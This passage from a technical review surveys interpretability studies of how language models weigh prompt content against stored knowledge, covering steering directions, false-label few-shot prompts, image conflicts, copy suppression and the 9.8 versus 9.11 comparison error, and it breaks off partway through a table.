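In one experiment, models were given a false statement, a question and an instruction to rely on either the statement or their own memory. If the statement is "The capital of France is London", the right answer is "Paris" when the model is told to ignore the statement and "London" when it is told to listen only to it. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly under both instructions, so one that always copies the statement or always recalls the fact scores zero. After further training on this task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 95 percent.

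Minder and colleagues then ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied attention outputs at the last position from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But when they decoded the model's intermediate states, the answer from the prompt had a low probability until after layer 24. This suggests that layers 12 to 16 carry the choice of source and later layers retrieve the answer.

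They also found that the choice lies largely along one direction in the state after layer 16. Call this direction *u*, with length 1. The intervention removes whatever the state already contains along *u* and puts in a fixed amount:

new state = old state − (part of old state along *u*) + *c* · *u*

Setting *c* to 6 makes the model answer from the prompt, and setting it to −6 makes it answer from memory. The model still scored 83 percent when this number replaced the written instruction. The same direction gave 73 percent on the standard instruction-following version of Llama, which had no extra training on the task. That was well above its score with written instructions. Similar directions worked in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) also looks for a steering direction, but one that works across several kinds of conflict, including those in retrieved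 documents and long conversations.

Minder and colleagues found *u* by searching for a direction that would flip the answer. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can find a direction that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, but there is good evidence that the model normally uses *u*. The direction also works in versions of the model that weren't used in the search. Versions of Llama whose states differed more along *u* between the two instructions did the task better, with a correlation of 0.908.

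This suggests that the model switches between the two answers, rather than running two mechanisms that compete until the stronger one wins. The layers that fetch "Paris" are partly different from those that fetch "London", but both answers depend on layer 24. Minder and colleagues propose that this layer loads one answer or the other according to the setting. If so, the model may never load the other answer, just as a password-locked model doesn't run its unused routine. Condition three of competition, that both mechanisms are active on the failing input, would then not hold.

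However, a control setting can also work by adjusting two pathways that both run, as the instruction input does in Cohen and colleagues' Stroop network. Since *c* could control the outcome in either case, a researcher would have to set *c* to 6 and check whether the model still computes "Paris" somewhere to tell these possibilities apart.

In both cases, a bad setting could cause a wrong answer even though recall and copying both work properly. Correcting the setting for that request would then be a better repair than permanently weakening either pathway. However, the control works better when the prompt states the answer outright, as in "(5+1)/2 = 7", than when the model has to work it out from a statement such as "5+1 = 8".

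*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) also challenges the idea that memory and the prompt act through separate, competing mechanisms. It argues that the same attention heads can carry information from both at once. Where they do, reducing a head's output to weaken one source also weakens the other.

### When a picture contradicts memory

Some models take images as well as text, so a picture can contradict a remembered fact just as a false sentence can. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed two such models pictures that defy common sense, each with an unfinished sentence. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT 7B gave "moon" a probability of 78 percent. With it, "moon" fell to 17 percent and "sun" became the most likely word at 26 percent. Over 436 examples,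 the model favoured the common-sense word only 27 percent of the time.

The researchers used the logit lens to select the 20 attention heads that most favoured the common-sense word and the 20 that most favoured the pictured one. Selecting heads this way would produce two groups in any model, but these groups also differ in where they attend, which is evidence that they have different functions. At the last position, the heads favouring the pictured word gave 61 percent of their attention to the image, compared with 29 percent for the other group and 22 percent for the average head.

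Next, they reduced the first group's attention to the image and increased the second group's attention to the text. LLaVA-NeXT then chose the common-sense word 74 percent of the time. The opposite change lowered the figure to 16 percent. In Gemma 3 12B, the rate for the common-sense word reached 83 percent. The same kind of change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

The models could still use the picture after the intervention. Reducing the same heads' attention to the image didn't change accuracy on ordinary questions about which objects a picture contained, whereas removing the image altogether reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The heads therefore matter much more when the picture conflicts with common sense than for routine questions.

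They also left the heads alone and blanked the 10 to 30 percent of the image that the picture-favouring heads attended to most. This brought back many of the common-sense answers, and their share levelled off at around 80 percent as more of the image was blanked. Blanking random areas did little. These results show that recall can determine the answer once the contradictory part of the picture is gone. It is harder to say whether recall also runs while the sun is visible, because the evidence for that comes mainly from the logit lens, which can mislead.

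The paper measures success by "factual accuracy", which is how often the model ranks the common-sense word higher. But the wolf in the picture is howling at the sun, so for someone who wants a description of it, the intervention turns right answers into wrong ones.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies errors caused by images. It tests five models on questions about what is normally true while showing them an altered image. The models were right 86 to 96 percent of the time when image and knowledge agreed, but only 17.7 to 55.7 percent of the time when they conflicted, because the models tended to report what was in the image. Size helped, as it did with capital cities, with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-VL scoring lowest and the 7-billion-parameter version highest.

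### Same training, different rules

All of these experiments test how an already trained model resolves a conflict. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained their own small models, of 26 million parameters each, to see whether the same training always leads to the same solution. In their study, two statements in the same document conflict. The facts change with every document, so remembering facts from training doesn't help.

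In Liao and Liang's artificial language, a document might give Anna's colour as red three times and later, once, as blue. The right answer is the latest value, blue. The latest value is also always the one that appears least often, so a model can score perfectly by choosing either the most recent value or the rarest. Liao and Liang varied how often the old value appeared and how far the update was from the question. They trained three models for each of 25 combinations, changing only the random seed, and all 75 were at least 99.9 percent accurate.

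To find out which rule a model had learned, they edited the documents so that red appeared once, at the start, and blue three times after it. Blue is still the latest value, but red is now the rarest. If the model relies on rarity, the edit should shift its preference towards red. If it relies only on recency, the edit should cause no consistent shift. If repetition strengthens a value, as it would for a head that adds up every match it finds, the preference should shift towards blue.

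In 13 of the 25 combinations, the share of documents that shifted towards red differed by more than 0.3 between the three models. In the most extreme case, the shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. Someone who examined only the first model would be very confident that repetition strengthens a value, but would conclude the opposite from the third. Testing more documents on one model wouldn't reveal this disagreement. Liao and Liang explain that training didn't favour either rule, because both gave the right answer on every training document.

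Even a single model could change its rule during training. One had a share of 0.34 after 10,000 training steps and 0.86 after 12,000, though its accuracy was perfect at both points. Models were much more consistent in when they learned to look up values, and they learned this sooner when the old value appeared more often.

Before that point, the models used a cruder shortcut, copying whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end of the document. Liao and Liang also ran their test at this early stage. In 32 of the 75 models, fewer than a fifth of documents shifted towards red. These models had not yet learned to look up values, so the test could not measure competition between recency and rarity, and the result does not show a firm preference for repeated values.

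Ordinary text probably leaves some rules equally undetermined, since the latest statement of a fact is often the one that appears least. GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B each come from a single training run, so some of the differences that Dotsinski and colleagues found between them may be due to chance rather than size or design. Training several copies of one model with different seeds, and looking for the same heads in each, would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

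## Copying a pattern and doing the task

In the iPhone prompts, the wrong answer comes from a false sentence about the very thing the model has to complete. Bad examples can mislead a model less directly. People often show a model a few solved cases and leave the last one for it to finish, a practice known as few-shot prompting or in-context learning. Suppose the cases sort words into plants, animals and sports, but with the labels swapped around:

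- tomato: sport
- tennis: animal
- lion: plant
- garlic: sport
- beet:

The right label for "beet" is "plant", but a model that copies from the examples will answer "sport". A plain induction head could not single out "sport", because it matches the current token, here a colon, and all three labels have followed a colon. To produce "sport", a head has to find the examples that resemble "beet", which are "tomato" and "garlic", and copy their label. This kind of copying therefore requires the model to have already categorized "beet".

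### Where true and false examples part

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt studied such prompts in *Overthinking the Truth*. They tested 11 models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on 14 standard datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. They also used a toy dataset much like the list above. In the main condition, each class had the same wrong label throughout a prompt, as vegetables do in the list.

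With 40 examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was on average 28 percentage points less accurate when the examples' labels were wrong than when they were right. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the wrong label that the examples had given to the input's class about twice as often as it did with no examples.

The researchers then read each layer with the logit lens, adjusting the scores so that a general preference for one label would not be mistaken for accuracy. In the early layers, GPT-J did about equally well with true and false examples. On all but two datasets, accuracy under the two conditions diverged between layers 13 and 14. From this "critical layer" on, accuracy rose with true examples and fell with false ones, and stopping after layer 16 gave better answers than the whole model on all but one dataset. Belrose and colleagues later found the same pattern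 in further models with their tuned lens. The tuned lens tends to show a model's final answer early. Because that answer is wrong here, the lens is unlikely to have produced the early lead for the right one.

Setting all attention heads after layer 16 to zero raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts with false examples from 37 to 48 percent, while zeroing the late MLP blocks changed almost nothing. Zeroing late attention heads didn't help GPT-NeoX, the largest model.

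Halawi and colleagues searched for the heads responsible by looking for ones that attend to the labels of examples in the same class as the new item. They picked the top five in GPT-J using only the toy dataset. Zeroing these five closed an average of 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between true and false examples on the other 14 datasets, and hardly changed accuracy with true examples. Zeroing five random heads barely reduced the gap.

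This is good evidence of a copying mechanism, because the researchers chose the heads by what they do on one task, and removing them narrowed the gap on others. Still, about 60 percent of the gap remained. Other components may also copy, or zeroing the heads may itself have done some damage. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the five heads closed just 15 percent of the gap on average and widened it on some datasets.

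### A later test with one repeated label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, ran a simpler test on six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. All eight examples were labeled "cat", and the item to classify described a dog. No model classified more than 12 percent of such items correctly, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the examples had balanced labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42 percent with seven "cat" labels to zero with eight.

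In Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens almost always ranked "dog" above "cat" in layers 9 to 11, but never did by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model encodes the right answer and then overrides it, as GPT-J seemed to do. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-J because Liu scored only items whose right answer was "dog". A lens that ranked "dog" higher for every input would also have scored 100 percent. Accuracy in the later layers also fell to 49 percent with balanced labels, so the misleading labels did not cause all of the drop.

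Liu's interventions give some reason to doubt that certain heads specialise in false labels. In Pythia 1B, copying the outputs of four heads from a run with correct labels recovered 88 percent of the lost probability of "dog". But zeroing the heads that contributed most directly to "cat" didn't restore "dog", and it reduced accuracy with balanced labels. These heads seem to promote labels in general, so zeroing them also removes useful copying. Copying the four heads' outputs may have worked simply because they carried the answer over from the run with correct labels.

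Copying also happens when the examples don't all have the same label. When Liu labelled them with a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models gave these five words 42 to 67 percent of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2 percent. Liu interprets this as copying overriding meaning, but a person who had seen only nonsense labels probably wouldn't answer "dog" either.

### A head that holds copying back

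In GPT-2 small, attention head L10H7 counteracts copying. It is one of the two heads that Ortu and colleagues strengthened to make the model output "Apple". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the head does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves "war" with the highest score.

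The head's weights fit this description. For 85 percent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except lowering the scores of tokens that the model was already predicting and that had appeared earlier in the text. This remaining behavior accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

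L10H7 makes "Google" less likely because other components are about to repeat it, not because the head favours facts over the prompt. When the right answer is itself a repeat, as "Mary" is in the "John and Mary" sentences, the head makes the right answer less likely. Someone who studied only that task could easily mistake the head for the source of an error, though it improves the model's predictions on ordinary text.

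Suppression also depends on how strongly the rest of the model copies. If a researcher removes the copying heads, L10H7 has nothing left to suppress, so its contribution changes. In the "John and Mary" task, L10H7 and a similar head account for 39 percent of the self-repair when researchers remove the heads that copy the right name. McDougall and colleagues don't explain when suppression is strong and when it is weak, so researchers can't yet use their account to predict which false copies will escape suppression.

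### Copying words, copying meanings and carrying the task

"Copying" covers at least two mechanisms. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. To find concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). They patched each head's output just before the word began and checked whether this made the second token, "ax", more likely. If it did, the head was probably carrying the whole word.

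They then gave Llama 2 7B lists of ten words to copy or transform, and replaced one kind of head's output with its average:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Gets worse |

Two other models behaved similarly, though the results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear. On English words, either route can produce the answer when the other is inactive. This meets one condition for competition, but both routes produce the same answer, so neither has to override the other. Their outputs can differ when exact wording matters. With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent.

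A third group of heads carries information about which task to perform. Todd and colleagues identified them in 2024, and Yin and Steinhardt describe the method in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* Researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task. The sum of the average outputs of these heads is called a function vector.

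Feucht and colleagues used translation to distinguish function-vector heads from concept heads. They took one prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and another that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Patching the concept heads from the first prompt into the second made the model write the Chinese for "child". Patching the function-vector heads instead changed the output language but not the word being translated.

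Olsson and colleagues had credited induction heads with learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt tested both induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing either kind reduced accuracy, but function-vector heads tend to behave somewhat like induction heads, and a few heads are both. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as when they lost random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

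The teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads matter more for this improvement in all but the smallest models. Describing few-shot performance as a competition between induction heads and "doing the task" would leave out the heads that matter most for few-shot tasks.

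### When the right answer is a step towards the wrong one

Models can also follow unusual examples without copying an answer from them. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". All six models they tested could learn to answer "7", even when the researchers kept that answer out of the examples.

In Gemma 2 9B, six late heads are mostly responsible for the shifted answer, which is one more than the true sum. Given 16 examples, the model gave the shifted answer 86 percent of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a prompt containing ordinary sums, it gave the ordinary answer every time. This result alone doesn't rule out that the patch supplied the ordinary answer itself. They also added the heads' original outputs to a prompt that merely repeats numbers,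 such as "2=2" and then "3=". Each head contributed part of a shift towards the next number up, so the heads appear to carry the instruction "add one".

On this account, the model first computes 6 and then adds one. The 6 is an intermediate result that the late add-one heads need to produce 7, not a competing answer. A logit lens might still show "6" as the top prediction in earlier layers and "7" in later ones, and removing those heads would make "6" the top prediction again.

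The model might handle the false labels in *Overthinking the Truth* the same way, first classing a beet as a plant and then converting "plant" to "sport". To test whether the models had simply learned to relabel the classes, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task. The early layers were no longer better than chance, so the researchers concluded that the meaning of the labels matters. This rules out a model that treats labels as arbitrary symbols from the start, but not one that works out "Positive" first and converts it later, because "Positive" was no longer one of the answers they scored.

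### Strategies that share parts

Rival strategies can even help each other develop. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer networks on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labeled characters and then a third to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. Since each class kept its label throughout training, a network could either copy the label from the current sequence or remember it from earlier ones.

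To see which strategy determined the networks' answers, the researchers swapped the two labels in a sequence, much like giving a language model false examples. Early in training, the networks followed the swapped labels. Later, they chose the label they had learned in training, as long as it appeared in the sequence.

The second-layer heads barely changed during this switch. They copy a label from the sequence under both strategies, and the first layer determines which label they copy. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that required reading labels from the sequence. It learned slowly, but much faster when they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memory. Parts of the memory-based strategy therefore helped the other strategy emerge, although the two competed over the first layer.

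These are toy networks trained on images, and the competition happens during training rather than within one answer. Yin and Steinhardt saw something comparable in larger models, where many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and changed role later. Shared heads may also explain why zeroing the label-promoting heads didn't work in Liu's experiment.

### Repetition and model size

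Copying errors attracted attention partly because some of them got worse as models grew. The Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest that included the redefined pi, collected 11 datasets on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) lists four likely causes, including a preference for repeating memorised text over following instructions, and examples that are correct but misleading. One task, Repetitive Algebra, gives a model many problems with the same answer before one with a different answer. Another, Resisting Correction, requires the model to copy an ungrammatical sentence without fixing it.

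*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks improved again in sufficiently large models. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made the scaling trend flat or U-shaped on all of them.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks. These models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Most scores on Repetitive Algebra were close to perfect, and all three models got better at Resisting Correction as they reasoned for longer. But Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it on Memo Trap, which asks for an unusual ending to a well-known phrase. The models may still be pulled towards repetition even where they score highly, since written reasoning gives them a chance to correct a bad first guess.

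### Error or obedience

As with the iPhone prompts, whether "sport" is a mistake depends on what the prompt's writer wanted. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment that swaps labels such as "hate" and "non-hate" and scores the swapped label as correct, because it tests whether models can learn a new relationship from examples. By that standard, GPT-J's five label-copying heads are part of an ability, and small models fail. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts earlier work in which models the size of GPT-3 eventually adopted reversed labels while smaller ones could not.

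The change from one answer to the other can be quite regular. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) presents a mathematical model that predicts how much probability a language model will give to flipped labels on financial news, based on the number of examples and the steering strength. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results. As with the capital cities, a single mechanism could produce this pattern just as well as two competing ones.

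Random labels offer a clearer case because they contain no consistent rule to follow. With 40 randomly labeled examples, GPT-J was still 15 percentage points less accurate than with correct labels, which is clearly a failure. (Liu found that random labels did little harm, but used only eight examples.) When the labels are consistently wrong, the user has to make clear in the prompt whether the model should follow the pattern or ignore it as a mistake. A novice programmer who keeps using the wrong method name presumably doesn't want the model to continue the habit. But someone who has deliberately swapped the labels does want "sport", and if the model answers "plant", its ordinary knowledge of vegetables has interfered.

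## Stray associations in comparing numbers

In the cases so far, a false sentence, a picture or a set of bad examples led the model towards the wrong answer. Models also make mistakes when nothing in the prompt is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, often answers 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Newer models no longer make this mistake. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, an online poll of four AI models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all gave the right answer.

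The Llama error is still a useful test case because researchers have proposed such different explanations for it. According to one, the model can compare decimals, but unrelated associations with the same digits interfere. "9.11" also looks like a date or a Bible verse, and these associations might raise its score enough to outweigh a correct comparison, which would be a case of competition. According to other explanations, the model never makes the correct comparison on this question, so there is nothing to outweigh.

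### Zeroing the Bible neurons

Meng, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tested the first explanation in *Monitor* (October 2024). Monitor is a tool that shows which neurons are active on a prompt and groups them by topic. It relies on a database that Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, produced by having a language model describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the 9.8 question, the tool brought up neurons described as relating to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. (Another case study in the same work concerns hidden knowledge about named people.)

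The Transluce team then gave the model 1,280 comparisons of this kind, and it got 55 percent right. Zeroing 500 neurons described as relating to Bible verses raised its accuracy to 76 percent. Zeroing random sets of neurons left it between 54 and 57 percent, so the improvement depended on which neurons were zeroed. Zeroing a combined set did slightly better, though Transluce gives the score as 79 percent in one place and 77 in another.

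They hypothesize that the neurons contribute the order of Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after 9:8, so a model that applied this order to decimals would treat 9.11 as larger than 9.8. They also offer three other explanations. Having many concepts active at once may interfere with the comparison, whatever the concepts are. The neurons may have mixed roles, so that zeroing them changes something other than Bible knowledge. Or the choice of neurons may be overfitted to this set of questions.

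Zeroing the neurons may merely have made the model favour shorter numbers. Every pair in the test compared a decimal with one digit after the point, from 6 to 9, with one that had two digits, from 10 to 13, such as 9.7 and 9.12, so the shorter number was always larger. Favouring shorter numbers would therefore raise accuracy even if the model was no better at comparing decimals. The random sets don't rule this out, since there is no reason to expect them to push the model in any particular direction.

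Testing the model on pairs such as 9.2 and 9.75, where the longer number is larger, would show whether zeroing the Bible neurons lets it compare decimals properly or makes it favour shorter numbers. A model that orders decimals like verses already gets this pair right, since 75 comes after 2. Zeroing the neurons should leave that answer unchanged if the model now compares decimals properly, but make it wrong if the model now favours shorter numbers. Pairs of equal length, such as 9.25 and 9.75, would show whether the change also does general damage.

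The neuron descriptions also need some caution, because they cover which texts activate a neuron, not what the neuron does to the output. Choi and colleagues report that the descriptions are about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. But a set chosen for Bible verses might include neurons that respond to any two numbers with punctuation between them. One could test the verse-order hypothesis directly by zeroing the neurons and asking the model whether verse 9:11 comes after 9:8. The model should get worse at this if the neurons supply the order of verses, but not if they only add clutter.

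### The same question in two formats

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer depends on how the question is laid out. The model was always wrong when the question had "Q:" before it and "A:" after it, but always right when the plain question was followed by "Answer:". The two prompts are almost the same, so they look like a good contrast pair.

Sandoval first suspected that the formatting tokens were taking attention away from the numbers. In layer 10, they accounted for 75.6 percent of the attention output in the failing format, compared with 59.4 percent in the working one. But changing their share from 40 to 60 percent did not affect the answer, so the larger share was at most a symptom of the failure.

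Sandoval next examined eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 that were more active in the model's official chat format, which tends to produce the error. He called them the "hijacker circuit", but steering them towards their values in the successful run never fixed the error. Neurons that respond to "9.11" were about as active when the model was right as when it was wrong. The most active one measured 1.68 in the plain format and 1.80 in the chat format. If associations with 9.11 cause the error, something else must determine whether they affect the answer.

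One intervention did work. Sandoval copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the plain run into the question-and-answer run, and the model gave the right answer. Copying in the other direction produced the error. The same patch at layer 9 or layer 11 failed.

The logit lens, however, showed no visible difference between the two runs until layer 25. There, "9" became the top prediction in the plain format, while in the question-and-answer format the top prediction was "both", at 36.5 percent, and "9" had only 0.3 percent. As in the counting experiments, an early component can affect the outcome long before a lens shows any difference.

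The lens output at layer 25 is also less informative than it seems, because 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with "9". A high score for "9" shows that the model is about to name a number, but not which one. To find out which, a researcher would have to let the model write "9." and then compare the scores of "8" and "11".

If the plain run had already worked out the right answer by layer 10, the successful patch may simply have supplied it. The two prompts have different lengths, and Sandoval copied values by position, so the output for one word could have been copied to a different word. This misalignment might explain why copying a layer's complete state produced gibberish, which Sandoval takes as evidence that the two formats use incompatible representations. If the positions matched, copying the complete state at every position would reproduce the rest of the successful run, at least for the next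 token.

### One observation, repeated

Sandoval reports that the layer-10 repair worked in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 99.7 to 100 percent. All the trials used one question at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The same prompt should give the same answer every time, so the thousand trials amount to a single observation. The confidence interval does not show whether the repair would work on other questions.

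For the same reason, it is strange that the chat format produced the error in 95 percent of runs instead of all or none. The paper also gives error rates such as 85 and 25 percent for models that Sandoval ran only ten times each, but ten runs can't produce either figure.

A small test with five pairs of numbers is more informative. In the question-and-answer format, the model correctly compared 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25, but it was wrong about 9.8 and 9.11 and about 10.9 and 10.11. The patch fixed the error on 9.8 and 9.11 but not the one on 10.9 and 10.11, although the paper elsewhere counts four of the five pairs as successes. An appendix also gives the question-and-answer prompt as the one that works. Anyone who builds on these results should first check which prompt produces the error.

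The paper's title refers to its most surprising claim, which concerns the 32 attention heads in layer 10, numbered from 0 to 31. According to Sandoval, copying any eight even-numbered heads repairs the error, copying seven never does, and no set of odd-numbered heads works. To explain this, Sandoval proposes that even heads compare numbers while odd heads do something else.

Head numbers are largely arbitrary labels, though. In this model, heads share some parameters in groups of four, each with two even-numbered and two odd-numbered heads. Swapping an even head with an odd one in the same group, along with their weights, would leave the model's computation unchanged. Nothing obvious in training would therefore separate even heads from odd ones, and a fault in the analysis code could produce the same pattern.

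The amount of testing is also hard to reconcile with the claim. The paper describes running every possible set of even heads and every possible set of odd heads 50 times each, which would take about 6.5 million runs, but it reports only "more than 3,000" trials in total. The division between even and odd heads needs replication with independent code before it can count as evidence about how models compare numbers.

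Sandoval also used sparse autoencoders to compare the 20 most active features in right and wrong runs. The runs shared only 2 of these features at layer 7, but 16 at layer 10 and 8 to 16 at the later layers listed. Some shared features were about 1.5 times as active in the wrong run. Sandoval interprets this as the wrong format "hijacking" the machinery that normally gives the right answer.

Some overlap is unsurprising, since the two prompts contain nearly the same words. But if the right and wrong answers come from the same features at different strengths, the failure is more like a single computation disrupted by the format than a competition between two mechanisms.

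### Numbers as digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, which Sandoval also cites, Levy and Geva (2024) argue instead that models store a number as separate digits rather than as one value. When Llama 3 8B added up several numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as though it had misread one digit.

Comparisons gave similar evidence. Levy and Geva asked the model to compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. If the model placed numbers along a line, a difference in the hundreds would be much easier to detect than a difference in the units. But it got 8 percent of pairs wrong when the hundreds digit differed, 3 percent for the tens and 6 percent for the units.

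To find the digits inside the model, they trained probes that place each digit on a circle:

digit t → (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

These probes recovered every digit of numbers left out of training 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. A similar probe for the whole value was right less than 1 percent of the time.

Levy and Geva then checked whether the model uses these digits. Reversing the state along a probe's two directions moves a digit to the opposite side of the circle, which should change the digit by five, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and came close in about half. A random number would match only 0.1 percent of the time. The digits therefore affect the output, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

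Storing digits separately doesn't by itself explain why a model would judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. Comparing digits one at a time after the decimal point gives the right answer, because 8 is larger than 1. To make the error, the model also has to treat the "11" as the whole number eleven and compare it with 8. Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers, so their experiments don't show whether this happens. If it does, the error doesn't require a competing mechanism, because the model makes a single, incorrect comparison.

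A study of another kind of comparison suggests that a model can represent the correct ranking internally even when it answers wrongly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 55 percent correctly, but a linear probe on its state at the end of the question picked the larger number 95 percent of the time. Unlike the probe in *Inside-Out*, this one used a state computed from the question alone.

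As Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge, the ranking might have little effect on the output, like the counts that Garcia found in Qwen3-8B. They also found a simpler cause of error in two other models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which nearly always named the second number regardless of the values. The wrong answer comes second in "9.8 or 9.11", so researchers should ask the question in both orders before looking for a more elaborate explanation.

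### Numbers as tokens, text and cues

Tokenisation could explain why a model would compare 11 with 8. Ni (2026) notes in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that models often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model compares the final tokens and answers that 9.11 is larger. Singh and Strouse (2024) showed in *Tokenization counts* that adding commas to long numbers affects accuracy in arithmetic by changing how the digits are grouped into tokens. With the usual grouping, the errors followed regular patterns.

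But the mistake doesn't require a single token for "11". Qwen2.5-7B splits numbers into single digits, as *Benford's Curse* (2025) explains, yet *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasons that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. So a model can evidently treat two separate "1" tokens as eleven, though this is only one example, and a model's written reasoning need not match its internal computation.

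Models also treat numbers partly as text when each number is a single token. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to judge the similarity of pairs of whole numbers below 1,000. Numerical distance alone explained about 61 percent of the variation in the answers. The number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other explained about 21 percent by itself, and the two together explained 73 percent. Labelling the numbers as integers reduced the influence of the characters but didn't remove it.

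Ni found that Claude Opus 4.6 could compare much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 before its accuracy fell below 90 percent, and attributes the difference to tokenisation, but these models differ in many other ways. A fairer test would be to train otherwise identical models with different tokenisers. Changing the tokeniser of an already trained model is a poor substitute. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried this during further training in *Number Cookbook*, and the model got worse at number tasks, perhaps because the change disrupted what it had already learned.

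The model might also combine several crude cues without working out which quantity is larger. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They used a weighted sum of cues to try to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base would prefer one answer. Two important cues were which number was larger, ignoring the units, and which unit was larger, ignoring the numbers.

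When the lengths were nearly equal, cues of this kind explained 76 percent of the variation in the model's preference, while the true difference in length explained only 2 percent. Other researchers have found similar collections of partial rules in arithmetic.

When a model compares 9.8 and 9.11, one cue might be that 8 is larger than the first 1, another that 11 is larger than 8, and a third that 9.11 has more digits. A list of logit contributions would then show components favoring each answer, like the words in the restaurant review. Weakening the second cue might correct the error. But none of these cues is a mechanism for comparing decimals, because each gives the wrong answer on some pairs.

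### Telling the explanations apart

The model may also be correctly comparing the numbers as software versions. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, points out that version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. Some newer models make the reverse mistake and treat versions as decimals. When Liang asked which "version" was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9 and gave a mathematical explanation. If the Llama error came only from this ambiguity, telling the model that the numbers are decimals should remove the error.

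A few simple tests could distinguish the main explanations. One is to ask a model whether 173.8 or 173.11 is larger, since neither number can be a date or a Bible verse (no book of the Bible has 173 chapters).

| Test | Associations outweigh a correct comparison | Model compares 8 with 11 | Model reads the numbers as versions |
|---|---|---|---|
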